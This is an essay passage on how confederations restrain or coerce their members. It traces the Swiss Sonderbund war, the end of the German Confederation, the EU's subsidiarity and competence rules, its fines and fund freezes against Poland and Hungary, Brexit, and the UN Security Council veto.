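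Arbitration partly took the place of a court. As Madison described it, each side in a dispute chose four judges from neutral cantons, and if the judges could not agree, they chose an umpire. Some later members had a special duty to mediate. When Basel joined in 1501, its treaty required it to stay neutral in conflicts between the other cantons and try to reconcile them. The cantons also jointly ruled conquered districts such as Thurgau, and a canton that left would have risked its share.

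After the Reformation, the Swiss Confederation had more Catholic cantons than Protestant ones, but the Protestant cantons included the richest cities. This rough balance made large wars unattractive. The cantons still fought four short civil wars over religion between 1529 and 1712, and the Confederation survived them all. The cantons governed themselves, but the people of Thurgau and Bern-ruled Vaud had no canton of their own.

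French armies invaded Switzerland in 1798. The cantons gave each other little help, Bern fell within weeks, and France imposed a unitary republic that the Swiss never accepted. Napoleon restored the cantons in 1803. An 1815 treaty united 22 of them under a Diet that could call on them for troops and money.

The next crisis was internal. Liberals in the larger Protestant cantons wanted a stronger union, which conservatives in the Catholic cantons feared. In 1844 Lucerne invited the Jesuits to run its higher religious education, and armed volunteers from other cantons twice tried to overthrow its government. In response, Lucerne and six other Catholic cantons formed a defensive league in December 1845, which their opponents called the Sonderbund, or "separate league". In July 1847 a majority of the Diet declared that the league violated the treaty of 1815 and ordered it to dissolve, but the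 seven cantons refused.

The Diet then made war on its own members, which Madison had thought a confederation could not safely do. It gave command to Guillaume-Henri Dufour, a general and engineer from Geneva, who raised about 100,000 men. The fighting began in early November. Fribourg surrendered on the 14th, Lucerne fell on the 24th, and the last of the seven cantons surrendered before the end of the month. About a hundred soldiers died. The Diet fined Neuchâtel and the half-canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden for refusing to send troops to either side.

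Madison was right that enforcement would mean war, but this war killed few people and it worked. The seven cantons had only about a fifth of the Swiss population. Dufour told his troops to spare civilians and prisoners, and he used overwhelming numbers so that his opponents could surrender without much bloodshed. Luck also helped. Austria and France sympathised with the Sonderbund, but the fighting ended before they could agree on what to do, and revolutions in Paris and Vienna kept both busy in 1848.

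The winners replaced the confederation with a federation. The constitution of September 1848 created a two-chamber parliament, partly on the American model, in which each full canton had two seats in the upper house. The federal government took over customs duties, coinage and the post, which gave it an income that no canton could withhold. The cantons kept their schools, churches, police and most of their courts. Most of the defeated cantons voted against the constitution, but the majority applied it to them anyway. The old treaty had no amendment procedure, and a unanimity requirement would probably have stopped the Swiss as it had stopped Congress.

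### The German Confederation and its two great powers

The German Confederation, founded in 1815, had 39 members at first. Austria and Prussia were each far stronger than any of the others. Members promised not to make war on each other and to bring their disputes to a Diet in Frankfurt, where Austria presided. The federal army consisted of ten corps of members' troops. Austria and Prussia each supplied three corps, Bavaria supplied one, and the smaller states together supplied the other three. The Diet could order members to send troops if another member defied it, a procedure similar to the one the Empire's Circles had used.

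The Confederation worked as long as Austria and Prussia agreed, and its members fought no war with each other for half a century. The Diet had almost no money or force of its own, but when its two strongest members agreed, they could also use it to impose policies on the others. In 1819, after a student murdered the conservative playwright August von Kotzebue, the Austrian minister Klemens von Metternich secured Prussia's support for a set of repressive laws, and the Diet passed them for every member. These Carlsbad Decrees imposed censorship and put the universities under supervision. States that had been allowing a freer press had to restrict it.

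The danger of a split became obvious in 1850. The ruler of Hesse-Kassel had quarrelled with his parliament and officials and asked the Diet for help. Austria and Bavaria prepared to send troops. Prussia had military roads through the territory and was trying to organise a German union of its own, so it sent troops too. Soldiers from the two sides exchanged fire near Bronnzell in November. Russia backed Austria, and Prussia gave way.

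In 1864 Austria and Prussia took the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark and then quarrelled over what to do with them. Prussian troops marched into Austrian-run Holstein in June 1866. Austria asked the Diet to mobilise the federal army against Prussia, and on 14 June the Diet agreed to a mobilisation by nine votes to six. Prussia's envoy declared the Confederation at an end.

Most of the medium-sized states, including Bavaria, Saxony and Hanover, fought on Austria's side. Their contingents had never trained together properly, and Prussia's army moved faster. Hanover's army surrendered within two weeks. On 3 July the Prussians beat the main Austrian and Saxon force at Königgrätz in Bohemia, and the fighting ended within seven weeks of the Diet's vote. The German majority had tried to coerce a great power, a harder task than the Swiss majority had faced in enforcing its decision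 on a fifth of the population.

Prussia annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and the free city of Frankfurt, where the Diet had met. The remaining delegates had moved to a hotel in Augsburg, where they held their last session on 24 August 1866.

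## The European Union and a written limit on the centre

The European Union has no troops to call up against a member, as a majority in the German Confederation did against Prussia in 1866. Its members have agreed on a written list of what the Union may do, a rule about when it may use those powers, and a court to settle disputes about both. They have widened the list several times since the 1950s, so the Union is a good test of whether a written rule can keep a growing centre narrow.

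The Union began in 1951, when France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. It now has 27 members and passes laws on farming, trade, pollution, product safety, asylum and much else. The European Commission, an executive with one member from each country, proposes laws. National ministers meeting in the Council usually pass them jointly with the directly elected European Parliament, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets them.

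This puts the Union somewhere between a confederation and a federation. Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch haulage firm, challenged a higher import duty on a chemical used in glue, and in 1963 the Court held that private parties could rely on the founding treaty in their national courts. A year later it held that the treaty overrides conflicting national law. The treaty stated neither rule explicitly. The Court had given the Union a direct legal link to individuals, which Hamilton thought every workable union needed. But national governments still carry out most EU law, with their own customs officers collecting duties and their own police making arrests.

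### Where subsidiarity came from

Subsidiarity is the rule that a higher level acts only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough. The idea is much older than the Union, and scholars often trace it to Johannes Althusius, a Calvinist jurist in the Holy Roman Empire who published his *Politica* in 1603. In his account, families join into guilds, guilds into cities, cities into provinces and provinces into a realm, and each larger body exists to do what the smaller ones need it to do.

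The best-known modern statement of subsidiarity is *Quadragesimo anno*, an encyclical Pope Pius XI issued in 1931, when Mussolini's government was bringing Italy's independent associations under its control. Pius called it an injustice for a larger body to take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. The principle's name comes from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning help, because the larger body is supposed to assist the smaller ones, not absorb them. The encyclical was moral teaching and was not written for judges to apply. West Germans drafting a constitution in 1948 considered including the principle, then left it out.

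The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* describes how the principle entered EU law. The Parliament proposed a version in 1984, the member states adopted one for environmental policy in 1986, and the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made it a general rule. The German states supported it because they feared losing their own powers to Brussels, while the British government wanted less legislation from Brussels.

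According to the Committee of the Regions' *Subsidiarity*, the Maastricht rule and a later protocol achieved less than people had expected, and a declaration at Laeken in 2001 drew attention to the Union's shortcomings. The Lisbon Treaty, signed in 2007, therefore gave national parliaments a role in policing the rule.

### Three rules and an invented directive

Subsidiarity is one of three limits in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, which appears under *Title I Common Provisions*:

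1. Conferral decides whether the Union has a power at all. It may act only within the powers that its members have given it in the treaties, and they keep the rest.
2. Subsidiarity decides whether the Union should use a power it has. Outside its exclusive powers, it may act only if, and only so far as, the members cannot sufficiently achieve the aim at national, regional or local level. The scale or effects of the action must also mean that the Union can achieve the aim better.
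3. Proportionality decides how far the Union may go. The content and form of what it does must not exceed what the treaties' aims require.

The second rule applies mainly to shared powers, which include the environment, transport, consumer protection and most rules for the common market. Once the Union has legislated on a shared matter, the members may not legislate on the same point until the Union withdraws. The rule does not apply to the Union's exclusive powers, such as trade policy, customs and monetary policy for the euro countries.

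Suppose the EU had no water laws, and the Commission proposed a directive capping how much fertiliser may wash off farms into any river or lake. A directive sets an aim and leaves each country to write its own law to achieve it. The proposal passes the first test because the treaties list the environment among the shared powers.

Under the principle of subsidiarity, the European Union may act only so far as its member states cannot. The Danube flows from Austria through Slovakia into Hungary, so Austria has little reason to restrict pollution from its own farmers for the benefit of Hungarians. No country downstream can solve the problem alone, but a common cap on pollution would solve it. When a Sicilian lake with no outlet is polluted, Italians suffer the harm and Italian authorities can stop it. The Commission should therefore continue to regulate rivers that cross borders and leave the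 lake to Italy.

An official could get the lake directive past the test by describing its aim differently. If Italy tolerates dirty lakes, Sicilian tomato growers have lower costs than Spanish ones, so the directive could aim at equal conditions for farmers throughout the common market. No member can create equal conditions across 27 countries by itself, so the directive would pass. The result of the test therefore depends heavily on how the Commission describes the aim.

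The last test is proportionality. A cap that lets each country choose its own methods would probably pass, but a ban on all fertiliser would fail because a milder rule would clean the water.

### The early-warning procedure

National parliaments can object to a proposed EU law by sending a "reasoned opinion" explaining why they think it breaches subsidiarity. *On the application of the principles of subsidiarity and proportionality* (2016), a protocol printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives them eight weeks from receiving the draft to do so. Each parliament has two votes, and in countries with two chambers, such as Poland, each chamber has one.

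With 27 members there are 54 votes. The Commission must review its proposal if it receives opinions worth a third of them, or 18 votes. For proposals on police cooperation and criminal justice, the threshold is a quarter, rounded up to 14. After this "yellow card", the Commission may keep, change or withdraw the proposal, but it must give reasons.

A majority of the votes, 28 or more, triggers an "orange card" for proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure. If the Commission keeps the proposal, either 55 per cent of the Council's members or a majority of votes cast in the European Parliament can reject it on subsidiarity grounds. Both bodies could vote the proposal down anyway, so the orange card mostly makes them discuss the objection first.

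The parliaments have reached the yellow-card threshold three times. The thresholds for 2013 and 2016 are based on 28 member states, because Croatia had joined and Britain had not yet left.

| Year | Proposal | Votes against | Votes needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on the right to strike across borders | 19 of 54 | 18 | The Commission withdrew it |
| 2013 | A European public prosecutor | 18 of 56 | 14 | The Commission kept it, and some members went ahead |
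| 2016 | Equal pay for posted workers | 22 of 56 | 19 | The Commission kept it, and it became law in 2018 |

The withdrawal of the strike proposal, the only withdrawal under the procedure, is weaker evidence that the procedure works than it seems. The Commission denied that the proposal breached subsidiarity. The proposal also needed every government's agreement in the Council, which it was unlikely to get, so the Commission may have withdrawn it because it would have failed anyway.

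The prosecutor investigates fraud against the EU budget. The Commission argued that national authorities were not protecting that money well enough. Several governments refused to take part, so the others created the office under a procedure that lets a group of members cooperate without the rest, and it opened in 2021. The freedom to stay out protected the governments that refused better than the yellow card did.

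The 2016 objections were more about wages than about which level of government should act. A posted worker is one whose employer sends them temporarily to work in another member country. Under the proposal, a Romanian builder posted to Belgium would have received the pay that Belgian rules required, making Romanian firms less competitive. Parliaments in eleven countries objected, all of them in central or eastern Europe except Denmark. The Commission replied that posting workers abroad is by definition a cross-border matter, which is hard to dispute. The parliaments had used the procedure to oppose a policy they disliked because they had no other way to object collectively.

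No proposal since 2016 has drawn enough votes for a yellow card. The European Parliament counts three yellow cards to date and no orange one. In 2022, a fairly busy year, the Commission received 32 reasoned opinions, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2023)640* (2023). Only four proposals drew more than one opinion, and none drew more than five. Five opinions carry at most ten votes, a little over half of what a yellow card requires.

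The 18 votes are hard to reach partly because at least nine countries' parliaments must read the same draft, reach the same conclusion and vote within eight weeks. Most parliamentary majorities also support their own government, which already has a vote in the Council and may want the law. In a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, complained that national parliaments seldom used their powers, and he called for an inquiry into why.

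Reformers have asked for twelve weeks instead of eight and for a lower threshold. The Commission opposes a lower threshold and, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*, says the members would have to amend the treaties to introduce one.

### What the Court of Justice has struck down

Member states can also challenge a law after it passes. A working paper that the European Parliament published in 2021 found that the Court had never annulled a measure for breaching subsidiarity. The paper proposed a separate chamber made up of the presidents of national constitutional courts, to overcome what it called political bias.

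Britain brought one of the early challenges, against the directive that limits working hours. In 1996 the Court reasoned that once the Council had decided to harmonise health and safety standards, doing so necessarily required action at the European level. The Sicilian lake raised the same difficulty, because when an aim is described as common standards, states acting separately cannot achieve it. The Court also treated subsidiarity partly as a duty to give reasons, which lawmakers could meet in a law's preamble.

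In 2016, in a tobacco case brought by Philip Morris, the EU's Court of Justice said it must check whether lawmakers were entitled to conclude, from a detailed statement, that the Union could better achieve the aim. This is somewhat stricter than reading the preamble, but the court still checks only whether the lawmakers' view was defensible. The first challenge from a national parliament came in August 2024, when 60 of the 577 deputies in France's National Assembly used a right under the French constitution to contest an EU regulation on asylum and migration.

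Challenges based on conferral, usually called competence cases, have been more successful. In 1998 an EU directive banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaty barred the EU from harmonising national health laws, so lawmakers relied on their power to improve the common market. Germany, which had voted against the directive, sued.

In October 2000 the Court annulled the entire directive. It accepted that different national rules on magazine advertising could obstruct trade, because magazines cross borders. But the directive also banned advertising on posters, in cinemas, and on café ashtrays and parasols, which did nothing to help trade. The judges said that the common-market power was not a general power to regulate the market, because a general power would contradict the rule that the Union has only the powers its members gave it.

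The victory limited the Union less than Germany had hoped. In 2003 lawmakers passed a narrower ban covering the press, radio, the internet and sponsorship of cross-border events. Germany sued again and lost in 2006. Lawmakers had learned from the first judgment which links to trade they needed to show, and they have since used the common-market power for many health measures. The Union did lose the power to ban local advertising such as posters, so public-health campaigners had to win those bans country by country.

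A more recent case concerned the 2022 directive on adequate minimum wages, which the EU passed even though the treaty excludes pay and the right of association from its powers over working conditions. Denmark, where unions and employers settle pay without a statutory minimum, asked the Court to annul the whole directive, with Sweden's support. In January 2025 the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, agreed that the EU had no power to pass it, according to Mondaq's *European Court of Justice partially annuls the Minimum Wage Directive*.

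In November 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled two provisions of the directive and upheld the rest, including the duty to promote collective bargaining. The Court's *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive* (2025) explains that the judges read the exclusion as covering only "direct interference" in setting pay, because the Union's power over working conditions would lose its substance if the exclusion covered every law that affected pay. They found direct interference in both annulled provisions. One listed what countries with a statutory minimum wage must consider when setting it, including purchasing power, the general level of wages and productivity. The other stopped those countries from lowering a minimum wage that they adjust automatically by an index.

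Denmark had a fair point that a directive on adequate minimum wages is about pay. The judgment still shows that an explicit exclusion can have some effect. The Union may encourage bargaining over wages, but it may not tell governments which criteria to use in setting them.

Competence review has had more effect than subsidiarity review, largely because judges find it easier. They can compare a law with a list of powers and exclusions. To rule on subsidiarity, they would have to predict how well 27 governments would have managed without the law and whether the result would have been good enough, and they understandably leave such predictions to politicians. A ruling against the Union would also usually contradict most of those governments, whose ministers had voted for the law in the Council.

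Both kinds of review are weakened by the fact that an institution of the centre conducts them. The Court often decides disputes between the Union and a member state, and when it reads EU powers broadly, it also widens its own. Germany's Constitutional Court has long reserved the right to judge for itself whether the Union has exceeded its powers. In May 2020 it used that right, ruling that the Court of Justice had been far too lenient in approving a bond-buying programme of the European Central Bank. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 and dropped them that December, after the German government affirmed that EU law comes first. The Commission and the German government thus ended the dispute without settling which court's claim to the last word was right.

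### Fines that members refused to pay

The Union usually deals with a member that disobeys by bringing an infringement case. The Commission first asks the government for an explanation, then takes it to the Court, which may rule that it has broken EU law. If the government ignores the judgment, the Commission can ask the Court for a fine. The Court can also impose daily penalties during a case to make a member obey a temporary order.

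Poland received two of these temporary penalties in 2021. The Czech Republic had complained that an open-cast coal mine at Turów, close to the border, was draining its groundwater. When Poland kept digging despite the Court's order to stop, the Court fined it €500,000 a day. The two countries settled in February 2022, when the fines had reached about €68 million. The second penalty concerned a new disciplinary chamber for judges, which the Court thought threatened their independence. The Court fined Poland €1 million a day from autumn 2021 and halved the rate in April 2023, after Poland had replaced the chamber. The fines ended that June at a total of more than €550 million.

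In December 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Hungary had restricted access to asylum procedures, unlawfully detained asylum seekers and removed people without following EU rules. Hungary closed the border transit zones where it had held applicants but left most of the other practices in place. In June 2024 the Court ordered it to pay €200 million at once and €1 million for each further day of delay, according to the Court's *Asylum policy* (2024). The judges called the breach unprecedented because Hungary was deliberately avoiding the whole of a common policy and shifting the work and cost to other members.

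Hungary did not pay the €200 million fine imposed by the European Court of Justice. Telex's *Hungary misses deadline for paying €200 million fine imposed by ECJ* (2024) reports that the Commission sent a second payment notice and was preparing to subtract the fine from EU money due to Hungary. According to Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel* (2026), the total had reached €930 million by June 2026, and the Commission was deducting it from Hungary's other EU funds.

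This is a clear improvement on the Holy Roman Empire, whose courts had to ask a neighbour of the debtor to send soldiers to collect. The Commission needs no army because it already holds money due to the debtor. But the penalty did not change Hungary's asylum policy. It costs €365 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the country's national income, and Viktor Orbán, the prime minister until 2026, could present it to voters as the price of guarding the border. The method is also better suited to members that receive a lot from the budget. It would be harder to use against a large net contributor, which could withhold its own payments in response.

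### The unanimity rule and the withholding of funds

Article 7 of the treaty contains a harsher penalty. If a country seriously and persistently breaches the Union's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law, the other members can suspend some of its rights, including its vote in the Council. A preliminary finding that a breach is likely needs four-fifths of the members, but the leaders of all the other members must agree that the breach exists before any rights can be suspended.

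The Commission began the Article 7 procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018. Each government promised to protect the other, which was enough to block the procedure. The drafters had excluded the accused country from the vote but had not provided for two accused countries at once. No member has lost its vote under Article 7, and the Commission ended the case against Poland in 2024 after a change of government.

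Since the members could not reach unanimity, the others turned to the budget. A 2020 regulation lets the Council suspend payments to a country if breaches of the rule of law put EU money at risk. Suspension requires only a qualified majority, normally 55 per cent of members representing 65 per cent of the population. Hungary and Poland argued in court that this was a way around Article 7. In February 2022 the judges disagreed, because the regulation protects the budget and applies only where the breach has a genuine link to the spending.

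In December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion intended for Hungary. The EU was also holding back money from its pandemic recovery fund until Hungary and Poland carried out judicial reforms. These sums were many times larger than the fines, and withholding them had some effect even on unwilling governments. Hungary passed laws in 2023 to give its judges more independence, and in response the Commission unblocked about €10 billion of other funds that December, a day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to veto membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions. Critics in the European Parliament thought the Commission had bought off a veto, and the Parliament sued the Commission.

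Larger changes came through elections. Polish voters replaced their government in October 2023, and within months the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion. Hungarians voted Orbán out in April 2026. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, described the turnout as the highest since the end of Communist rule (The Brussels Times, *EU restores funding to Hungary after anti-corruption reforms*, 2026). Péter Magyar's new government amended more than 100 laws and gave more powers to an anti-corruption authority. In October the Council released €4.2 billion of the suspended money (Xinhua, *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds*, 2026). Most of the rest had lapsed during the suspension.

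The following month the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for a €10 billion recovery payment, according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026). The asylum dispute continued after Orbán left office. According to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026), a deal was within reach on 2 December, but Magyar wanted to keep strict border controls and the Commission insisted on full compliance with the Court's rulings. By then the fines totalled about €1.1 billion.

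The frozen funds probably helped the opposition, since Magyar could promise to recover the money. Their effect is hard to separate from that of inflation, corruption and other things voters disliked. Even so, freezing funds influenced governments more than the fines or Article 7 did.

It also took the Union into matters its members had never handed over. The EU cannot legislate on how Hungary appoints its judges, but it could offer billions of euros for changing the system. One defence is that a country joins voluntarily and promises to keep independent courts, and that taxpayers elsewhere are entitled to honest accounts. Even so, a centre that distributes large sums will have influence over subjects outside its listed powers.

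### Whether the limit failed

It is easy to argue that the written limit failed. The coal and steel authority of the 1950s has become a union with a currency, a border agency and a large body of law. Subsidiarity has been in the treaty for over thirty years, and the Court has never annulled a measure for breaching it. Some of the growth came before the members had written the powers into the treaties. A review by the UK government describes extensive past use of what is now Article 352, which lets the Union act towards a treaty aim when no other article gives it the power. In the 1970s the members used it for environmental laws, more than a decade before they added a chapter on the environment to the treaty.

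Defenders of the Union reply that its members chose all this. Article 352 requires the Council to act unanimously. Every member must ratify a new treaty, and voters have sometimes rejected one. Danes rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and accepted it the next year only after Denmark won exemptions, including one from the single currency. French and Dutch voters stopped a proposed EU constitution in 2005, though much of its content returned in the Lisbon Treaty. If the members keep agreeing to give the centre more work, its growth is not encroachment.

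This reply is right about most of the growth, but it treats a country and its government as the same thing. Ministers in the Council can together pass a law that their own parliaments might have refused, then blame Brussels for it at home. Regions have even less protection. Bavaria could lose control of a subject because ministers in Berlin agreed to an EU law, even though Article 5 explicitly mentions the regional level. Germany amended its constitution in 1992 to give its states a say in such decisions, which protected them more than the wording of Article 5 did.

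The need for unanimity also makes existing powers as hard to take back as new ones are to grant. When the Court reads the treaty broadly, a single government that likes the result can prevent the others from correcting it. The members' failure to reverse a judgment is therefore poor evidence that they all agree with it.

The Union cannot tax income or raise an army, powers that its members have kept. Its budget is about 1 per cent of the members' combined national income, whereas their own governments spend nearly half. Changing how the Union is funded requires the unanimous agreement of the member governments and approval within each country. All 27 governments agreed, and all 27 countries gave their approval, when the EU borrowed up to €750 billion for recovery from the pandemic, the largest expansion of its finances so far.

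The EU depends on its members for money, but this has not left it short of funds as it did the American Congress. Customs duties belong to the Union by law, and members' contributions are small enough to pay without much strain. Much of the money also returns to particular farmers and regions, which gives governments a local reason to keep paying. Dougherty found that American states with the army nearby had a similar reason to pay.

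Subsidiarity itself therefore did little to limit the Union's power. The members' vetoes over tax and treaty change, the explicit exclusions and the lack of any European force limited it much more. A rule that lets the centre act when it could do a job better will seldom stop a centre that thinks it could. The rule still has some value, because it obliges the Commission to explain why it wants to act.

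### Brexit as a lawful exit

Members also kept the right to leave. Article 50, which the Lisbon Treaty added, lets a country withdraw under its own constitutional rules. The country gives notice, and its membership ends after two years unless the country and the Union agree on another date. The other members do not have to approve its decision.

Before Britain's referendum on membership, Prime Minister David Cameron sought a stronger limit on the centre. In February 2016 the other leaders offered a "red card". If national parliaments with more than 55 per cent of the votes objected to a proposal on subsidiarity grounds within twelve weeks, the Council would stop considering it unless lawmakers changed it to meet their concerns. That meant 31 of the 56 votes at the time, far more than the parliaments had ever reached. The offer hardly featured in the campaign and lapsed when 52 per cent of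 voters chose to leave that June.

Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave the European Union. In December 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that Britain could still withdraw the notice and remain a member without the other members' consent. After two years of argument in Parliament and several extensions, it left on 31 January 2020. Nobody disputed its right to leave or sent troops to stop it, whereas the American federal government had sent troops against the seceding states in 1861.

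Britain agreed to pay its share of commitments it had made as a member of the Union, and its exporters lost automatic access to the common market when it left. Northern Ireland has a land border with the Republic of Ireland, which stayed in the Union, and neither side wanted customs posts on it. Northern Ireland therefore still follows many EU rules on goods, though it no longer elects anyone to the European Parliament.

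Most economists think leaving has made Britain poorer than it would otherwise have been. No other member has followed. Marine Le Pen's party in France and the League in Italy had both campaigned against the euro, and both dropped the idea of leaving it after the British vote. Their voters may have grown fonder of the Union, or they may have seen the harm leaving can do. Bader's objection to Nozick, that people may stay somewhere only because moving is too hard, also applies to countries.

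## The UN Security Council and an enforcer that its strongest members can block

The European Union can fine a member and withhold its EU funding, but it has no army. The United Nations Security Council has the narrow purpose of keeping international peace. It can order every country to stop trading with an aggressor, or authorise a war against it, and all 193 UN members have promised to carry out its decisions. But China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States are permanent members, and any of them can veto a decision. The Council can therefore act against a weak state that none of the five protects, but not against the five themselves.

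### Collective security and its conditions

Under collective security, all members promise to act together against any member that attacks another. Nobody knows beforehand which member that will be, whereas an alliance such as NATO prepares for an attack from outside, usually by an enemy its members can name. A government in a collective security system may therefore have to defend a country it dislikes against a country that buys most of its exports.

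The political scientist Inis Claude set out what such a system needs in *Swords into Plowshares* (1956). Governments must believe that an attack on a distant country threatens them too, be willing to punish a friend, and trust other governments to join in. Beyond these attitudes, nearly every country must belong, economies must depend enough on trade for sanctions to hurt, and states should be partly disarmed. Power must also be spread widely enough that no state can resist the rest.

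How easily states can jointly stop an aggressor depends on how power is spread among them. If ten states are equally strong, the other nine outmatch an aggressor by nine to one, and several can stay out without changing the result. If one state has 40 per cent of all military strength and six others have 10 per cent each, the six have an advantage of 60 to 40 only if they all fight. If two of them stay out, the advantage is gone. Nuclear weapons make an aggressor even harder to stop, since a country that would lose the war can still destroy its opponents' cities.

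The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War set up in 1920, met few of these conditions. In October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member. Within days the League judged Italy the aggressor, and about fifty governments then cut off arms and loans to Italy and most imports from it. They left out oil, which the Italian army badly needed. The United States had never joined the League, and its companies went on selling oil to Italy. Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France wanted Mussolini's help against Germany, and in December newspapers revealed that their foreign ministers had agreed to offer him much of Ethiopia. Italy, whose air force had used mustard gas, took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League dropped its sanctions in July. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler later that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within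 a week. The League's strongest members didn't need a veto to limit its response, because each member decided for itself how much to do.

### What the Charter lets the Council do

The founders of the United Nations wanted a council that could give orders. Suppose that one member invades another. The UN Charter of 1945 provides for these steps:

1. The victim may fight back at once and ask other states for help. Article 51 preserves this right of self-defence until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.
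2. The Council takes up the invasion. Under Article 24, the members give it primary responsibility for international peace and agree that it acts on behalf of them all.
3. The Council decides under Article 39 whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Its compulsory powers depend on this finding.
4. Under Article 40, it may call for a ceasefire or a withdrawal without yet judging who is in the right.
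5. Under Article 41, it may order sanctions, such as an end to trade, flights or diplomatic relations. Article 25 obliges every member to comply.
6. If sanctions fail, or the Council expects them to fail, Article 42 lets it use armed force by air, sea or land.
7. Under Article 43, members were to sign agreements with the Council, setting out which troops they would hold ready for it.

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a decision on anything except procedure needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. A permanent member can abstain without blocking the decision. As *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains, a permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the draft otherwise had enough votes to pass. The article also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only when the Council is trying to settle the dispute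 peacefully, so a permanent member accused of aggression may still vote on sanctions or force against itself.

Article 2(7) protects self-rule by barring the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, except through enforcement under the steps above. The exception is wide because the Council itself decides what threatens the peace. Since the end of the Cold War, it has found such threats in civil wars, a military coup in Haiti and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime, which came close to passing a law for the whole world.

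No court routinely reviews the Council's decisions. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets governments froze after a Council committee listed him as a supporter of terrorism, came closest to a successful challenge. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the European measure against him because he had been given no chance to answer the evidence. The Council then appointed an ombudsperson to examine complaints from people on the list.

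No state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement to supply the Council with forces, the step that mattered most for its strength. The military chiefs of the five permanent members began discussing these forces in 1946. The Soviet Union wanted each power to supply the same number of troops, ships and aircraft, which would have limited the American share to what the weakest power could supply. The others wanted each to give what it had most of. The five also disagreed about where to base the forces, and by 1948 the talks had stalled.

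The Council therefore has no army and instead authorises willing states to use force, usually with the phrase "all necessary means". Those states supply the troops, choose the commanders and largely decide when to stop. UN peacekeepers mostly monitor ceasefires with the consent of the parties, and they too depend on members for troops and money. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes a UN financial crisis that is cutting resources for peace operations. Like the American Congress of the 1780s, the UN assesses what each member owes and then waits for the money.

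### Korea, Kuwait, Libya and Ukraine

The Council's record on large wars depends heavily on who the attacker was and who happened to be in the room.

| Case | Attacker | Key Council vote | Who supplied the force | What became of the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | North Korea | 7–1 for military help, Soviet Union absent | South Korea, the United States and 15 other countries | Grew from repelling the attack to uniting Korea |
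| Kuwait, 1990–91 | Iraq | 12–2 for force, China abstaining | A coalition led by the United States | Kept in 1991, reused in 2003 |
| Libya, 2011 | The Libyan government, against its own people | 10–0 for force, five abstaining | NATO members and a few Arab states | Grew from protecting civilians to helping overthrow the government |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Russia | 11–1 to condemn the invasion, Russian veto | Ukraine, with Western weapons | None existed |

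The Council could act in Korea only because the Soviet delegate happened to be absent and could not cast a veto. He had been boycotting its meetings since January 1950 because Chiang Kai-shek's defeated Nationalist government still held China's seat. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. Two days later the Council recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack and restore peace in the area, and in July it asked the United States to name a commander.

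By October that commander, Douglas MacArthur, had driven the North Koreans back to the old border. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote and nobody has a veto, backed a plan to unify the country, and MacArthur's troops went north. China then sent a huge army, and the war continued until 1953, killing more than two million people. The Soviet delegate had returned in August 1950 and blocked further action by the Security Council. In response, the Assembly passed a resolution called Uniting for Peace, which lets it recommend collective measures, including force, when a veto stops the Council, though governments are free to ignore its recommendations.

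The Council came closest to working as its founders intended when Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. It demanded a withdrawal that day and imposed a trade embargo four days later. Iraq soon declared Kuwait a province. In November the Council authorized the use of force if Iraq did not leave by 15 January 1991. The Soviet Union, in its last full year, voted in favor. Yemen voted against, and the United States promptly ended its aid to the country.

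The United States sent more than 500,000 troops, but other governments, chiefly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, covered about $54 billion of its $61 billion in costs. The coalition freed Kuwait in late February and did not go on to Baghdad. For once, most of Claude's conditions held. The aggression was plain, Iraq was much weaker than its opponents and sold little besides oil, and no permanent member wanted to protect it. Oil also gave rich countries a strong interest in the outcome, which they had not had in the case of Ethiopia or most other victims.

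The authorisation had no end date. In 2003 the United States and Britain argued that it still allowed them to use force against Iraq, because Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire. Most other governments disagreed, and the Council had refused to pass a new resolution. Nobody could stop the invasion, however.

In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces began shooting protesters in Libya, and by mid-March they were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi. Although Libya had not attacked another country, the Council authorised states to protect civilians there. It ruled out a foreign occupation. Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained. French, British and American aircraft stopped the advance within days, but NATO went on bombing for seven months, until rebels had captured and killed Gaddafi. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that a limited operation to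 protect civilians had drifted into regime change.

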